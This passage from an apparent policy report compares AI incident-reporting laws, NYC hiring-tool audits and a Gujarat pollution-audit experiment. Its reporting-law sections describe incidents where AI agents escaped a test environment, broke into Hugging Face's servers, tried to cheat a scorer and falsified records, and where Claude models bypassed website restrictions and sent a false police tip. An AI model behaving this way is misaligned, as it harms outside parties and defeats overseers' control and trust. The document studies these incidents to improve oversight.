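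The complaint about secrecy is stronger. Consumer Reports argues that what happened in a crash on a public road should rarely count as a business secret, yet companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the narrative, the part that best explains a crash. NHTSA still receives the full text, so its own work does not suffer, but researchers cannot check whether the agency has missed a pattern. Bot Mutiny notes that the filing for the recall query also marks the total number of school bus incidents as confidential. Outsiders therefore know that most of the incidents happened after the correction, but not how many.

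Waymo's best defence is its overall safety record. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes the company's claim that it has twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo also said the November correction made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Human drivers are a low standard for comparison, and five other vehicles passed the same bus in the incident on 12 January.

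Both claims come from Waymo, and testing the first requires counts of injuries and miles driven. Outsiders get reports of the more serious crashes under the Standing General Order, so a company cannot easily understate those, but they must rely on the company for the mileage. If the claim is right, it counts against sweeping restrictions. Taking Waymo's cars off Austin's roads for eight hours of every school day would have moved many of its passengers into cars driven by people, who by Waymo's figures injure pedestrians far more often. The claim is a much weaker argument against reporting or recalls, because the cars stayed in service while Waymo installed the November 2025 correction, and a low average injury rate does little to protect a child stepping off a bus in front of a car with a known fault.

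## Incident reporting laws for frontier developers

In the United States, a robotaxi company has five days to report a crash that sends one person to hospital. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now also require the companies that train the most capable AI models to report incidents. But the three state laws cover only much rarer and more serious events, and California officials decided that the attack on Hugging Face was not one of them.

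California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, two days before OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice sets specific deadlines for these reports. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can sign the code or show in some other way that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's powers to enforce these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

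### Who reports what, and to whom

The table compares AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025; GPAI means general-purpose AI). The EU fine comes from the AI Act itself.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
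|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Same | Same | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| Reportable event | "Critical safety incident" | Same | Same | "Serious incident" |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from establishing the incident or having reason to believe it happened | 72 hours from having reason to believe it happened | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days from learning of the model's involvement |
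| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Same | No separate deadline |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| What becomes public | Anonymised yearly summary, from January 2027 | The same, from January 2028 | The same, from January 2029 | The code does not require publication |
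| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Every frontier developer in the three states has to report incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined under these laws for failing to report. A $1 million fine would be less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

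The state laws define a critical safety incident in nearly identical words. It must be one of four things:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or takes them, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
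4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human supervision to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

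All of this harm has to come from "a single incident", which excludes most compounding risk. If one fault in a model caused 10,000 separate losses of $200,000 each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single loss would come near the threshold.

The EU rules set a much lower threshold for reporting. Companies that sign the code have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. They have 15 days for serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, and for breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Harm to one person is enough, and the company must report even if it only has good reason to suspect that its model was involved. The deaths and delusions in the ChatGPT lawsuits could therefore be reportable in Europe, whereas the state laws would cover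 them only if a chatbot's flattery could count as a loss of control.

### Why the Hugging Face attack fell below California's threshold

According to GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), California officials said the attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, while OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. The different definitions used by California and the EU largely explain this.

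Agents that had evaded their developer's control carried out the cyberattack without meaningful human supervision. Their conduct fits the definition of a catastrophic risk, but the damage was too small. Nobody was killed or injured, and rebuilding some servers and replacing credentials cost far less than $1 billion. The attack therefore doesn't qualify as any of the first three kinds of incident.

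The fourth is a closer call because it has no minimum level of harm. The agents tried to cheat on the test without the scorer noticing. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, so one could argue that it was not meant to provoke escaping and cheating. Several hundred agents breaking into another company is also at least some evidence of a greater risk of catastrophe. But escaping from a network is not in itself deception, and investigators found agents falsifying their records only in small experiments. The officials' conclusion is defensible, but a cautious developer could have interpreted the law as covering the incident.

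New York's and Illinois's laws set stricter deadlines but use the same definition, so they would have made no difference even if they had been in force.

The EU code's definition of a serious cybersecurity breach explicitly includes cyberattacks and sets no minimum cost or number of victims. OpenAI found Hugging Face's credentials among its agents' files on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July. The code also requires an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must include a root cause analysis that covers the inputs that led to the model's behaviour and any safeguards that failed. But the company writes this analysis itself, and the public may never see it.

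None of these reports would have prevented the attack, because each deadline starts when the company learns of an incident that has already happened.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, according to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

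In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip went to spam. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The false tip was not a critical safety incident under the state definition, because it injured nobody, did no comparable damage and was aimed at the police rather than Anthropic's monitoring. Haiku is also Anthropic's line of smaller models, so this one may not have taken enough computing power to train to count as a frontier model.

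The EU rules probably do not cover it either. If detectives had believed the tip and pursued an innocent person, the company might have had to report a breach of that person's rights. Since they did not, it was a near miss, which the code defines as a serious incident that could have happened but did not. Signatories have to report data on near misses only when they can reasonably connect them with a serious incident that did happen. The other actions on government websites are harder to classify. Bypassing a restriction could mean anything from ignoring a notice to breaking into an account, and only the second looks like a serious cybersecurity breach.

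Shorter deadlines would not have helped the police much. If a company takes 58 days to notice an event and reports it two days later, it has met every deadline in the table except the 24-hour one for imminent danger to life. To help companies notice events sooner, the code requires them to monitor outside sources such as news reports and incident databases, and to give outsiders a clear way to report problems, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). But outsiders had little information in this case, because a tip in a spam folder does not show which company's AI sent it.

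None of the reporting duties in the table requires a developer to notify the people or organisations its model has harmed. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials, but it did so voluntarily. A duty to notify victims would place little burden on developers, and for harm to third parties it may help more than a report to a state office, because victims can change passwords or discard false evidence straight away.

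### Near misses without a flood of reports

GovAI's first proposal is to make near misses reportable. Of the suggested fixes, this one would have had the best chance of preventing the Hugging Face attack. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. If near misses had to be reported within 72 hours, a regulator would have been told around 29 May, about 40 days before the escape on 8 July. California's 15-day deadline would also have been early enough for the May warning, but a report on the 27 June alarm would not have been due until 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's servers.

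The report would have helped only if someone had understood it. OpenAI's own leaders did not recognise the importance of what they were seeing, and California's reports go to an emergency management office. The office has hired at least one specialist, who contributed to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. The guide lists the sorting of incident information among the choices that will determine how well the law works.

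Critics of near-miss reporting usually object that the authorities would receive too many trivial reports. If the frontier developers together ran 100 million agent tasks a year, and an agent got around a restriction in one of every 10,000, they would file 10,000 reports a year. That is slightly more than the road safety regulator NHTSA expects under its crash reporting order. Reviewing them at the pace of NHTSA's staff would take about 6,900 hours, or four full-time employees. But an agent's transcript can take 50 hours to read. If the most interesting quarter of the reports took that long, the authorities would need more than 70 people, or AI tools to do most of the reading.

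So the number of reports is less of a problem than the work of understanding them. The answer is probably to define near misses narrowly and divide them into two groups. A developer might have 72 hours to report that an agent had left its test environment, entered a system without permission or acted on an outsider's website. It could report lesser cases as a monthly total, much as robotaxi companies report minor crashes monthly. The EU code already lets a company combine similar incidents in one report. Under these rules, the May warning and the Philadelphia tip would both have been reportable, the second as soon as Anthropic found it.

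### Incidents before release

GovAI also wants the rules to cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The state laws already do this in part. Their reporting forms must cover whether an incident involved internal use of a model, and large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, normally every three months. SB 53 applied to OpenAI's tests in July, but the attack fell outside the law because it did too little harm. Extending the law to internal use would not change that.

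Still, two gaps remain. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a model that misbehaves halfway through training may not have reached the threshold yet. The EU code avoids this gap by covering a model's entire life cycle. The second gap is that the fourth kind of incident excludes behaviour that a test was designed to provoke. This exception is sensible while the behaviour stays inside the test, since researchers should be free to find out whether a model will deceive them, but it should end as soon as the model affects anyone or touches any system outside the test.

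### Keeping the evidence

An investigator also needs records. According to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026), the state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the company must keep. SB 53 has a five-year retention rule, but it covers only the passages that a company redacts from documents it publishes. The EU code's rule is more useful because it requires signatories to keep the information they gather about an incident for at least five years, but it does not clearly extend to the model itself.

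A good rule would have to apply before anyone knows about an incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that by the time a company becomes aware of an incident, the relevant information is often scattered and easily overwritten. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days and takes two months to notice a false tip, it will have no logs of it left to examine.

Text logs take up little storage. If the about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face investigation averaged three million tokens each, they would total roughly 18 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Privacy is a stronger objection to keeping logs than storage, because the logs of a released product contain customers' conversations. A rule could require developers to keep full records of tests and internal use, which involve few or no customers, and to keep other records for a shorter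 time.

Requiring developers to keep an isolated copy of the model is riskier, because the dangerous system would still exist and someone could steal it. But a copy, which the outside investigators at OpenAI lacked, would make it possible to test whether the model misbehaves again.

Even complete records may be misleading. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that models trained by reinforcement learning have an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that researchers lack reliable ways to reduce the problem. Investigators should therefore check a model's account against logs it could not alter, such as those of the servers it contacted.

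### Will companies report against themselves?

A report can become evidence against the company that files it. In Illinois, one of the two recipients is the attorney general, the only official who can sue for the fines. The three states exempt incident reports from public records requests, but officials can still use them in a case. The European Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but according to act legal, it remains to be seen whether that will hold in practice.

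Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $5 million in lost sales and legal bills. If the company hides the incident and is found out, it pays the same $5 million plus a $1 million fine. Hiding is then cheaper on average unless the company thinks the chance of discovery is above 83%. A $15 million fine would lower that threshold to 25%. Legal protection that halved the cost of reporting, with the fine still at $1 million, would lower it to 42%.

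This is why GovAI recommends trying safe harbours, which spare a company some legal consequences if it reports promptly and candidly. The protection should be narrow. It could waive the fine for a problem the company itself reveals, and stop lawyers from using the report in court. Victims would still have to be able to sue, and to use the company's ordinary records as evidence, or the safe harbour would shift the losses back to third parties. A company that files a misleading report, as the robotaxi company Cruise did, should lose the protection.

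Employees can also make it riskier for developers to hide incidents. California and Illinois protect staff whose job is to manage these risks if they tell the authorities about a violation of the law or a specific danger to the public. New York's law has no such protection, according to DLA Piper.

It is unclear whether fear of lawsuits contributed to OpenAI's silence before the attack. Its staff saw the warnings but underestimated them, and a safe harbour would not have corrected that. Legal protection seems more useful for reports written after an incident, when lawyers are reviewing what the company says.

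### Investigations and shared lessons

Neither the states nor the EU requires an independent investigation, but GovAI wants one for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. If the test were whether a model had broken into an outsider's systems, the Hugging Face attack would qualify and the Philadelphia tip would not. That seems about right, because a regulator can fairly easily check a company's explanation of one false tip, but not its explanation of an incident involving hundreds of agents and several warnings the company missed.

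New York could require more information after an incident without a new statute, because the office that enforces the RAISE Act can require it by rule. SB 53 gives California's office no comparable power. That office must review incident reports, but these need to contain little more than a date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. The law gives the office no express power to demand the underlying transcripts. SB 53 also requires another state department to recommend updates each year to the definitions of frontier models and developers, but this duty does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

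GovAI's last proposal is that developers plan how to fix their failures, that someone check that they do, and that the lessons reach the rest of the industry. Other companies clearly had something to learn from the Hugging Face attack, since Matias and Zhang write that developers soon identified similar incidents at other firms, which nobody had discovered or disclosed before. The yearly summaries are far too slow to spread such lessons. If Illinois's officials review an incident early in 2027, it may not appear in a summary until January 2029. Because there are so few frontier developers, a summary may also have to be very vague to stay anonymous.

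More detailed reports are more dangerous if they leak. A full account of how an agent escaped could help a developer fix the same weakness, but it could also help a criminal exploit it. California's brief initial reports contain little that an attacker could use, while the EU's final reports, which list inputs and failed safeguards, could be quite valuable to one. A confidential bulletin could avoid most of this risk by naming the weakness and the remedy but leaving out the exact method until the affected companies had fixed the weakness. Regulators would still have to protect the full reports at least as well as the developers do.

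GovAI points out that the public has learned of recent incidents from researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies their agents attacked, although reporting duties were already in force. This suggests that the duties miss important events, but outsiders cannot tell how many reports California has received, because the reports are confidential and the state's first summary is not due until January 2027.

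### Open models and agents

The state laws decide who must report mainly by how much computing power went into a model. Matias and Zhang object that computing power is a poor guide to what an AI agent can do. They write that researchers at the University of Toronto showed in June 2026 that freely available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads from device to device. By early 2026, people had also deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents. Half of the downloaded tools were for use in unconstrained environments, and most of those could perform actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer.

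Reporting by the developer works badly for downloadable models, because the developer cannot see how people use a model once they have downloaded it, and so cannot know that an incident has happened. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole chain of companies that supply and run AI, and the criteria to include a system's autonomy, its tools and the setting in which it works.

This is a strong argument about where the risk lies, but it is harder to turn into a reporting duty. California's legislators deliberately exempted smaller companies, though they accepted that later laws might have to cover them. A criminal who releases a worm will not file a report, and a small business may not know that its agent has misbehaved. Matias and Zhang also note that there are no standards for what counts as an AI incident, so thousands of inexperienced reporters would describe similar events in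 different ways.

The most workable version would base the duty to report on the event instead of the model. Any business whose agent entered someone else's system without permission could be required to report it, whichever model the agent ran on. Hosting companies could report the attacks they detect, and victims could report as well. The state laws already let members of the public report incidents, but officials do not have to read those reports, and the form is for incidents that involve frontier models. California and Illinois encourage but do not require developers to report incidents with less powerful models.

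GovAI's call for more reliable ways to attribute agents to their operators is especially important here. Only OpenAI's files showed whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. If the attacker had run a downloaded model on a rented server, there might have been no company with matching files.

### One federal rule or several state ones

The three states' incident reporting laws share a definition and require nearly the same facts, so a company could meet every deadline by sending all three states the same short report within 72 hours. Companies often complain that separate state laws create a patchwork of conflicting rules, but for incident reporting that complaint is weak so far. DLA Piper's lawyers describe the laws as arguably an emerging national standard. Differing rules would become a real burden if other states chose different definitions, or if these three fixed theirs in different ways.

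California and New York may accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to their own, though New York would still require copies of the reports. Illinois accepts a federal rule only if it also requires independent audits comparable to those Illinois requires, so a federal law on reporting alone would leave Illinois's law in place unless Congress overrode it.

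Congress can override, or preempt, state law, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where that happens. The federal FRONTIER Act was still a proposal at the start of December 2026, so it had not changed any of the state duties. If Congress passes it, its effect on those duties will depend on the final wording. States could still require more if the act set only a minimum, but if it barred them from regulating the subject, their reporting rules would end and New York's office would lose its power to add to them.

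Under a single national rule, one federal agency could receive incident reports from every developer and afford more technical staff than three state offices. But if Congress copied the states' definition of an incident and barred the states from changing it, another attack like the one on Hugging Face could still go unreported, and no state could fix the problem. Overriding the state laws before a federal reporting duty took effect would be worse, because in the meantime American law would not require frontier developers to report even a catastrophe as an AI incident.

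## Two audit laws put to the test: hiring software in New York and factories in Gujarat

When a hiring tool wrongly rejects people, there is no incident to report, so someone has to examine the tool's results to find the fault. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to hire auditors to do this. A much older scheme in the Indian state of Gujarat requires factories to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Researchers have studied how much the authorities and the public learned from both sets of audits.

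### What New York's audit computes

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to help screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results online and tell candidates who live in the city that it uses the tool. According to Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

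The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool recommends 240 of 400 men and 135 of 300 women, the selection rates are 60% and 45%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.45 ÷ 0.60, or 0.75. This fails the four-fifths test because it is below 0.8. If the tool gives scores instead of recommendations, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor makes these comparisons for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women.

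The ratio is easy to calculate but is weak evidence of whether a tool works. Software that picked applicants at random would get a ratio close to 1 for every large group. The required calculations also leave out age and disability, so they would be irrelevant to the age claim in the Workday case.

Combining data can hide a problem too. Suppose ten employers each screen 100 men and 100 women with the same tool. Nine of them pass 50 men and 50 women, while the tenth passes 50 men and 25 women. The tenth employer's ratio is 0.5, but the combined ratio is 0.95. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's official guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), allows employers to rely on a combined audit if they contributed data to it or are using the tool for the first time. The audit can combine data from employers hiring for different kinds of jobs. Auditors may also leave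 out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

Local Law 144 does not require the employer to act on the audit result. An employer could post a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, although it might face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

### Who decides whether the law applies

The employer decides, at least initially, whether the law applies to its hiring tool. Under the city's rules, as described in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law applies if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement.

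Under New York's law, an employer that gives the hiring software's score 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each needs an audit. Another employer using the same software does not need one if it gives the score 30% and the interviews 35% each. An applicant cannot see these weights, and an employer can change them or describe them differently. The vendor has no duty under the law, even though it built the tool and usually controls the data an auditor would need to examine the model itself.

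The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but it is unclear from the law whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement. The department has relied mainly on complaints, and in its guidance it asks complainants for the name and type of the tool. Applicants whose employer never told them about the software are unlikely to know these details.

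### Looking for audits at 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for the audits as if they were applying for jobs. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers had drawn 391 employers at random from a list of mostly organisations that had hired recent Cornell graduates, so the sample leaned towards professional jobs. They checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

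The students found audits at 18 of the 391 employers and notices to applicants at 13. Among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

The study cannot show that the roughly 95% of employers without a posted audit were breaking the law. An employer without one may use no such software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the law. It may be waiting for an auditor, or may have posted its audit where the students did not look. It may also be ignorant of the law, or be hiding an audit. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that don't, an uncertainty that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

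The number of employers that the law covers is unknown. If only 14 of the 267 employers used covered tools, all of them complied, but if half did, only about one in ten complied. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One that used such tools elsewhere had stopped using them for New York jobs.

The posted audits looked surprisingly good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), said that many tools on the market, if not most, fell below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. One employer had taken down a report with two ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

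Selective posting could easily produce this pattern. Suppose 100 employers get audits and 30 have a ratio below 0.8. If 50 of the 70 with good results post them, but only two of the 30 with bad results do, then about 4% of the posted audits show a ratio below 0.8, compared with 30% of all audits. Combining data across positions may also explain part of the pattern, since the overall figures at pymetrics did not show the failures at individual positions.

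Employers have a reason to hide bad results. Wright and colleagues estimate that an employer committing one violation a day for a year would be fined at most $547,500. A discrimination suit can cost far more, so a lawyer might reasonably advise a client to risk the fine rather than publish evidence that plaintiffs could use. President Trump's 2025 order to federal agencies has reduced the threat from regulators, but private plaintiffs such as Derek Mobley can still sue.

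The audits also did little to help applicants. The students searched an average of 17 pages without finding a notice and 19 without finding an audit. None of the 13 distinct reports explained its results well enough for an ordinary applicant to use them. Even a clear report would leave applicants with a hard choice, because employers do not have to offer human review to everyone or publish how biased their human reviewers are.

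The law may still have done some good. Wright and colleagues think its most likely benefit is that it makes employers measure their tools and ask whether they need them. The company that stopped using its tools in New York is an example. Whether that company's applicants are better off depends on how fairly its recruiters treat them.

### The Comptroller checks the enforcer

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read policies and complaint data, and made test calls to 311, the city's helpline. They also checked the department's own review of 32 companies that had published audits.

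The helpline performed badly. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

The department had found one problem among the 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. Nobody had fully investigated these potential violations, and some companies may have had more than one. Academics and campaigners had already identified all 32 companies as having posted audits, so the comparison cannot show how common violations are among employers that posted nothing.

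The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is a weak defence, because it had relied on complaints made through a helpline that lost most of the test calls. It agreed to ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. Citing limited resources, it declined to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to look for violations without a complaint, but the Comptroller's office concluded that it had that power.

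The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a new research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm expects tougher enforcement and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

More staff should help the department answer complaints and spot poor audits, but the staff would still have to establish how much weight an employer gives its software before calling a missing audit a violation. The department wrote the rule about weight, so it could probably widen the rule without waiting for the city council to change the law.

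### Auditors who depend on the companies they check

A regulator that reads every audit still depends on the auditors' honesty. New York bars auditors from working for the employer or the vendor, or having a financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor chooses the auditor and pays the fee, and the city keeps no list of approved auditors. An auditor who reports a ratio of 0.75 may lose the client to one who finds a reason to report 0.82.

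*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested the effect of removing this conflict of interest. Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the air and water, and report to the state's pollution regulator.

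The scheme's rules included sensible safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. Yet factories typically paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although properly auditing a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

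### Four changes at once

The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 and included 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system, while the other 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A common fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and leave a small profit.
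3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Checking one measurement in five can deter a lot of cheating. If an auditor invented one reading at each of ten factories, the chance that at least one would be checked is about 89%.

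The table compares the two groups. "Just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum. The dust figures come from the end of the second year.

| | Factory chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| All readings that auditors reported as within the limit | 83% | 68% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
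| Dust readings just under the limit, according to repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for boiler dust, while the repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. Reporting a level just under the limit made a factory look compliant without arousing suspicion, as a much lower level might have. The new system made this practice much less common but did not end it.

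Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 in the second year. These firms reported more pollution at factories under the new system than at those that had hired them directly. The improvement therefore came at least partly from changing the terms of the auditors' work, not merely from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

### Honest reports and cleaner factories

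About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

The size of the overall effect depends partly on a few very dirty factories. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the factories that cleaned up had been far above it and mostly stayed above it.

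The regulator's penalties probably explain why. It threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in over 70% of cases when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when they found it below one and a half times the limit. An honest report was therefore much riskier for the worst polluters than for a factory slightly over the limit.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300, but they call these figures tentative. They measured the effects over only two years. With more time, auditors might have learned to collude with the people checking them.

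The experiment introduced the changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus may have had an effect, but something else could have changed at the same time. The changes also seem to depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, a factory could bribe even a randomly assigned auditor. If factories could choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still attract clients, even with repeat measurements. A government that adopted only the common fund might therefore not get the same results as Gujarat.

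### What carries over to AI

Repeat measurements would suit hiring audits fairly well. A second auditor with the same records should get the same impact ratio, and New York has so few posted audits that checking a fifth of them would be cheap. But auditors may choose different records, because the city sets no detailed rules for the period or region an audit covers, or for artificial test data when real data are scarce. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to gain access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two honest auditors could therefore report impact ratios of 0.75 and 0.85 for the same tool, so the city would need to set rules for these choices before treating a difference as a sign of cheating.

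Many other AI risks have no agreed measurement. In Gujarat, engineers could repeat a measurement by sampling the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same equipment, and compare the result with a legal limit. No instrument measures how strongly a chatbot encourages delusions, and even the clinicians who judged ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI often disagreed. A regulator could not reward auditors for accuracy without a reliable measurement to check their results against. If it rewarded them for agreeing with one another instead, they would have a reason to adopt the same tests and could all miss the same fault.

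Random assignment needs a supply of competent auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and any of them could collect the standard samples. Few organisations can test the most advanced AI models, and an auditor may need months to understand a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work. That would save time but give the auditor and the company longer to become friendly.

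Payment from a common fund is easier to transfer to New York, because it does not depend on how anyone measures the risk. The city could charge employers a fee and use the money to pay auditors it chose. An auditor could then examine one vendor's tool for all its New York customers and report the results for each employer and type of job, which would avoid dozens of separate audits of the same software. The city would need the vendor's cooperation, though, since the law now places duties only on employers and employment agencies.

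Honest audits also need consequences. Gujarat's dirtiest factories had reason to fear their regulator, whereas Local Law 144 only requires an employer with a bad result to publish it. Wright and colleagues suggest setting a minimum impact ratio, which would give the results some force, but a fixed ratio is unreliable for small groups. If a tool recommends 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women, the ratio is 0.70, yet a difference of three people could easily be due to chance. A minimum would also give auditors a number to aim for. When Gujarat's factories chose their own auditors, dust readings clustered just under the limit, and impact ratios could cluster just above a minimum of 0.8. New York would do better to change who selects the auditors before or when it sets a minimum.

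None of this would make an employer submit an audit in the first place. In Gujarat, about 30% of the factories filed no report in a typical year of the experiment, often claiming that the scheme did not cover them. The new system made no clear difference to how many filed. New York could require every large employer to file a short yearly statement naming any screening software it uses and explaining why that software does or does not need an audit. Failing to file would be a violation that anyone could see, and investigators could check the explanations. Without such a statement, the city cannot tell an employer that has no tool from one that is hiding a bad audit. Employers with no screening software would have to file a form with nothing to report, like the empty monthly returns that NHTSA abolished, but one page a year is a small burden.

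## Outside assessors and compulsory audits at AI laboratories

An auditor can calculate an impact ratio from an employer's hiring records without understanding the software. To judge whether an AI company has control of its own agents, an auditor needs far more, including unreleased models, training records, monitoring systems and the reasons behind managers' decisions. Companies have mostly decided for themselves whether outsiders may see any of this. In 2026 several gave outside assessors access, negotiating the terms separately each time. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of frontier developers from 2028, and these voluntary arrangements give some idea of what such audits could find and what might obstruct them.

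### One report on four companies

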